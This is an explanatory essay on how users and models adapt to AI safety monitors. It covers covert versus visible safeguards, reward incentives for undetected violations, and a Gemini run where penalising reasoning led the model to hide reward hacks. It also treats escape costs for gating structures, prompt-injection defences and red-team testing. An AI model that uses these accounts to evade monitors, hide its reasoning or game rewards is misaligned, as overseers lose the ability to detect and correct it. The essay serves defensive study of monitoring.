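People who mean no harm may also respond to frequent interruptions by disabling the checks. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, the share of Claude Code's command-line users with rules that pre-approve some shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had either skipped permission checks entirely or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

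Users reject only 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they still use their judgement when a question seems worth answering, although they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

A stricter monitor can stop fewer dangerous actions overall if it annoys more users into switching it off. Suppose one monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions but 40% of users switch it off, while a milder one catches 80% and only 10% switch it off. If dangerous actions are equally common among all users, the strict monitor stops 57% of them and the milder one stops 72%.

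### Hiding the threshold

If users adapt to what they know about a monitor, operators could keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy isn't a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn the rule from its results.

Partial knowledge can be worse than full knowledge for honest users. Suppose the threshold is 70 but users believe it is 72. Those who score between 70 and 72 do nothing, and those who score between 72 and 80 lower their scores to just under 72. Because of this 2-point error, the monitor stops everyone who originally scored between 70 and 80, although they would all have passed if they had known the true threshold.

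*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the classifier's error rate when users have to estimate the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. In the example, if everyone adapts, secrecy stops 150 harmless requests and 25 harmful ones that would otherwise have passed, so it adds more errors than it prevents. An operator might still prefer secrecy if letting a harmful request through is more than six times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The price of opacity can also be negative, because users' mistaken estimates sometimes correct the classifier's errors. In an experiment with loan data, secrecy most harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer other people's results to learn from.

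### The hidden safeguards in Fable 5

Anthropic faced this choice when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model had visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and another safeguard for requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the AI development safeguard made Fable's answers less effective without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed it in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

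Researchers and developers objected within hours, and the company reversed the policy the next day. It would now send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice every time. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. The company said hidden safeguards can cover a narrower range of requests, which let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms. It called its choice the wrong tradeoff and apologised. It also told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

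The theory supports part of this reasoning. Users can see from each notice which side of the threshold a request fell on, so they learn the rule faster and the operator needs a wider margin. In the invented example, that margin adds 300 false alarms. But the 0.03% is a firing rate, so it doesn't show how narrow the hidden safeguard was.

A hidden false alarm is also worse for the person it affects, who may rely on a deliberately weakened answer. A visible notice would let them rephrase the request, complain or use another tool. If a visible false alarm wastes a minute and a hidden one wastes an hour, a hidden safeguard does less total harm only if it raises less than a sixtieth as many false alarms. Users can't report false alarms they don't notice, so the operator loses evidence about how often they occur. Because nobody knows which answers are affected, people working on AI would have reason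 to distrust any poor answer.

Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it appalling to lose access to his work tools in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

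Making the safeguard visible addresses Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's about who may use the model for AI research. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred that Anthropic drop this category of refusals entirely.

An operator can tell users about an intervention while keeping the rule behind it secret. Under the revised policy, users learn that a safeguard has fired, but they don't need to know the classifier's weights or exact threshold. Each notice still reveals some information, but it lets users recognise a false alarm and respond to it.

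### Training a model against its monitor

Training can adapt a model to a monitor without anyone intending it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects that they broke a safety rule. If breaking the rule adds *R* to the reward, the penalty is *P* and the monitor detects the violation with probability *t*, the violation pays when

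*R* > *tP*

Suppose *R* is 1 and *P* is 5. A violation that the monitor detects 60% of the time loses 2 points on average, while one that it detects 10% of the time gains half a point. Training therefore discourages the first kind and encourages the second. Any violation detected less than 20% of the time gains points on average, so a better monitor leaves fewer such violations but may not eliminate them. Baum argues that more training can then make an agent less safe, because the agent gets better at avoiding detection. How far a real model follows these incentives depends on whether it ever produces undetected violations during training.

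Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one of the company's own training runs, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the following changes over the course of training:

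| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

Reward hacking had probably increased, but an operator who counted suspicious terms would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. If the features of the solutions track reward hacks accurately, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from about 89 to 80. Hacking-related terms fell much more, which suggests that the model also discussed the hacks it still mentioned more briefly.

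A trigger that fired whenever the reasoning mentioned a hack would therefore have missed 11.2% of them at the start and 36.4% at the end. An invented set of rewards shows why:

| What the model does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task properly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

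Without the penalty, training rewards shortcuts more than proper attempts, whether or not the model mentions them, so the reasoning remains a useful signal. With the penalty, a shortcut the model mentions gets less reward than a proper attempt, but one it doesn't mention still gets the highest reward. The signal worked because mentions and shortcuts usually occurred together, but the penalty rewarded the model for taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

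Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline, although it comes from a single comparison. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

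*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study from 2025, found that including a monitor of the model's reasoning in the training reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents as long as the optimisation was weak. But a developer who relies on this has to know when the optimisation becomes too strong, and can't tell that from the monitor's alarms.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not fully protect it either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* trained a small model on text puzzles and penalised certain words only in its final output. A model's output depends on the reasoning before it, so reasoning that looks safe can make a safe-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both. Google's comparison run showed no sign of a large effect like this, but developers should still retest a signal after training.

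### Targets that operators can meet without improving

Operators face a similar temptation when their managers judge them by a single number. Users complain about false alarms immediately, while misses may go unnoticed for months, so operators usually face pressure to reduce false alarms.

Suppose the team in the first example must keep false alarms below 1% of harmless requests. Raising the threshold from 70 to 80 cuts the rate from 2% to 0.5%, but the monitor then catches only 60 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 85, even before anyone adapts. A target for false alarms should therefore come with a limit on misses, measured on a test set that the team can't change.

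A team can also choose a flattering unit. Auto mode raised false alarms on 0.4% of actions in Anthropic's test. If these occur independently, the same monitor produces very different figures for longer periods:

| Unit | Share with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| One action | 0.4% |
| A session of 26 actions | 10% |
| A session of 100 actions | 33% |
| A week of 520 actions | 88% |

All four figures are correct. The rate per action is best for comparing classifiers, while the weekly figure is closer to what a heavy user notices. The choice of denominator also changes the rate. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 Codex actions, the seven denials were 0.07% of all actions but 1% of the 720 that the monitor reviewed.

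Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that auto mode blocks actions it should block without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure combines correct blocks with false alarms, so it can't establish either claim. False alarms alone would produce it if each session contained 26 harmless actions.

### Which gates are harder to escape

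Escaping a conjunctive gate takes only one low score, while a gate that acts on either trigger forces the user to lower both.

Suppose a request is 5 points above the threshold on one signal, where each point costs $2 to remove, and 8 points above on another, where each point costs $3. The user can escape a conjunctive gate by making only the cheaper change, which costs $10, but must make both changes to escape an either-or gate, which costs $10 + $24 = $34. If getting through is worth $20 to the user, they will escape only the conjunctive gate. The difference in cost is smaller when one change lowers both scores.

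The either-or gate raises more false alarms (1,421 against 49 in the earlier example). Conjunctive gates therefore work better for honest mistakes, where nobody is trying to lower a score, and either-or gates work better for deliberate misuse that could do serious harm.

Auto mode combines both structures. Its classifier is a cascade, so an action runs if either stage clears it. Its defense against hostile instructions hidden in web pages or files, however, has two separate layers. A probe scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious, and the classifier then checks what the agent tries to do. Anthropic points out that an attack has to get past both.

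The company Trajectory Labs tested this defence with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but without it the average success rate was still only 0.09%, or about two attacks in 2,160 if each model faced all 720 attempts. Because the models resisted nearly every attack without the monitor, the test is weak evidence of what the monitor adds. The result for OpenAI's Codex is stronger evidence, since Auto-review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so neither result measures how well a monitor withstands attackers who have adapted to it.

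### Defences against adaptation

One defence is to withhold from the classifier any text that the agent can reword without changing what it does, as auto mode does with the agent's explanations. In strategic classification terms, this raises *c*. The agent can easily describe a deletion in reassuring terms, but it can't remove the deletion from the command without also removing the harm. For the same reason, the classifier is instructed to judge a command by its real effect, so if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program.

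The agent's own words can still reach the classifier through delegation. When Claude Code delegates part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instructions replace the user's messages, so everything the second agent does may look authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the agent delegates the task, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. The classifier runs again when the results come back, in case the second agent read something that misled it.

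Withholding a model's explanations from a monitor can remove reasoning that would reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action. *CoT Monitoring* found that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective for detecting reward hacking than watching only its actions and outputs. Anthropic found that the agent's messages made its classifier worse, but the two findings are compatible because the monitors look for different faults. Anthropic considers the approaches complementary. A check on actions can stop a model that conceals its reasoning, and a separate monitor of the reasoning can catch a plan before any single action looks dangerous.

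Random audits help because a user or model can't avoid them by lowering a score. They also help auditors interpret a fall in alarms. If alarms drop by half and the share of faults among cases that raised no alarm stays low, the system has probably improved. If that share rises, the faults may have become harder to detect. Auditors need evidence unaffected by the adaptation. In Google's training run, reviewers who read only the reasoning would have missed much of the hacking, but the solutions still showed signs of it.

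Operators can also test whether a repaired monitor recognises new attacks or only the ones they used to repair it. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, in a two-week pilot:

1. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and identified those that auto mode missed.
2. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations.
3. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.
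4. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

On the held-out set, auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the held-out set also began at 12%, its rate fell to about 8%, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied.

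Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The company doesn't report how the false alarm rate changed. More context can reduce both misses and false alarms, as it did when researchers stated the limits of each request. But a stricter classifier would also have caught more attacks, so either could explain the improvement. Comparing the false alarms of the old and new versions on the same harmless actions would distinguish the two explanations.

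The held-out attacks also came from the same testers as the shared ones, before anyone could adapt to the stronger classifier. A held-out set becomes less useful each time its results guide another repair, so later rounds need new attacks, preferably from people who have attacked the current version.
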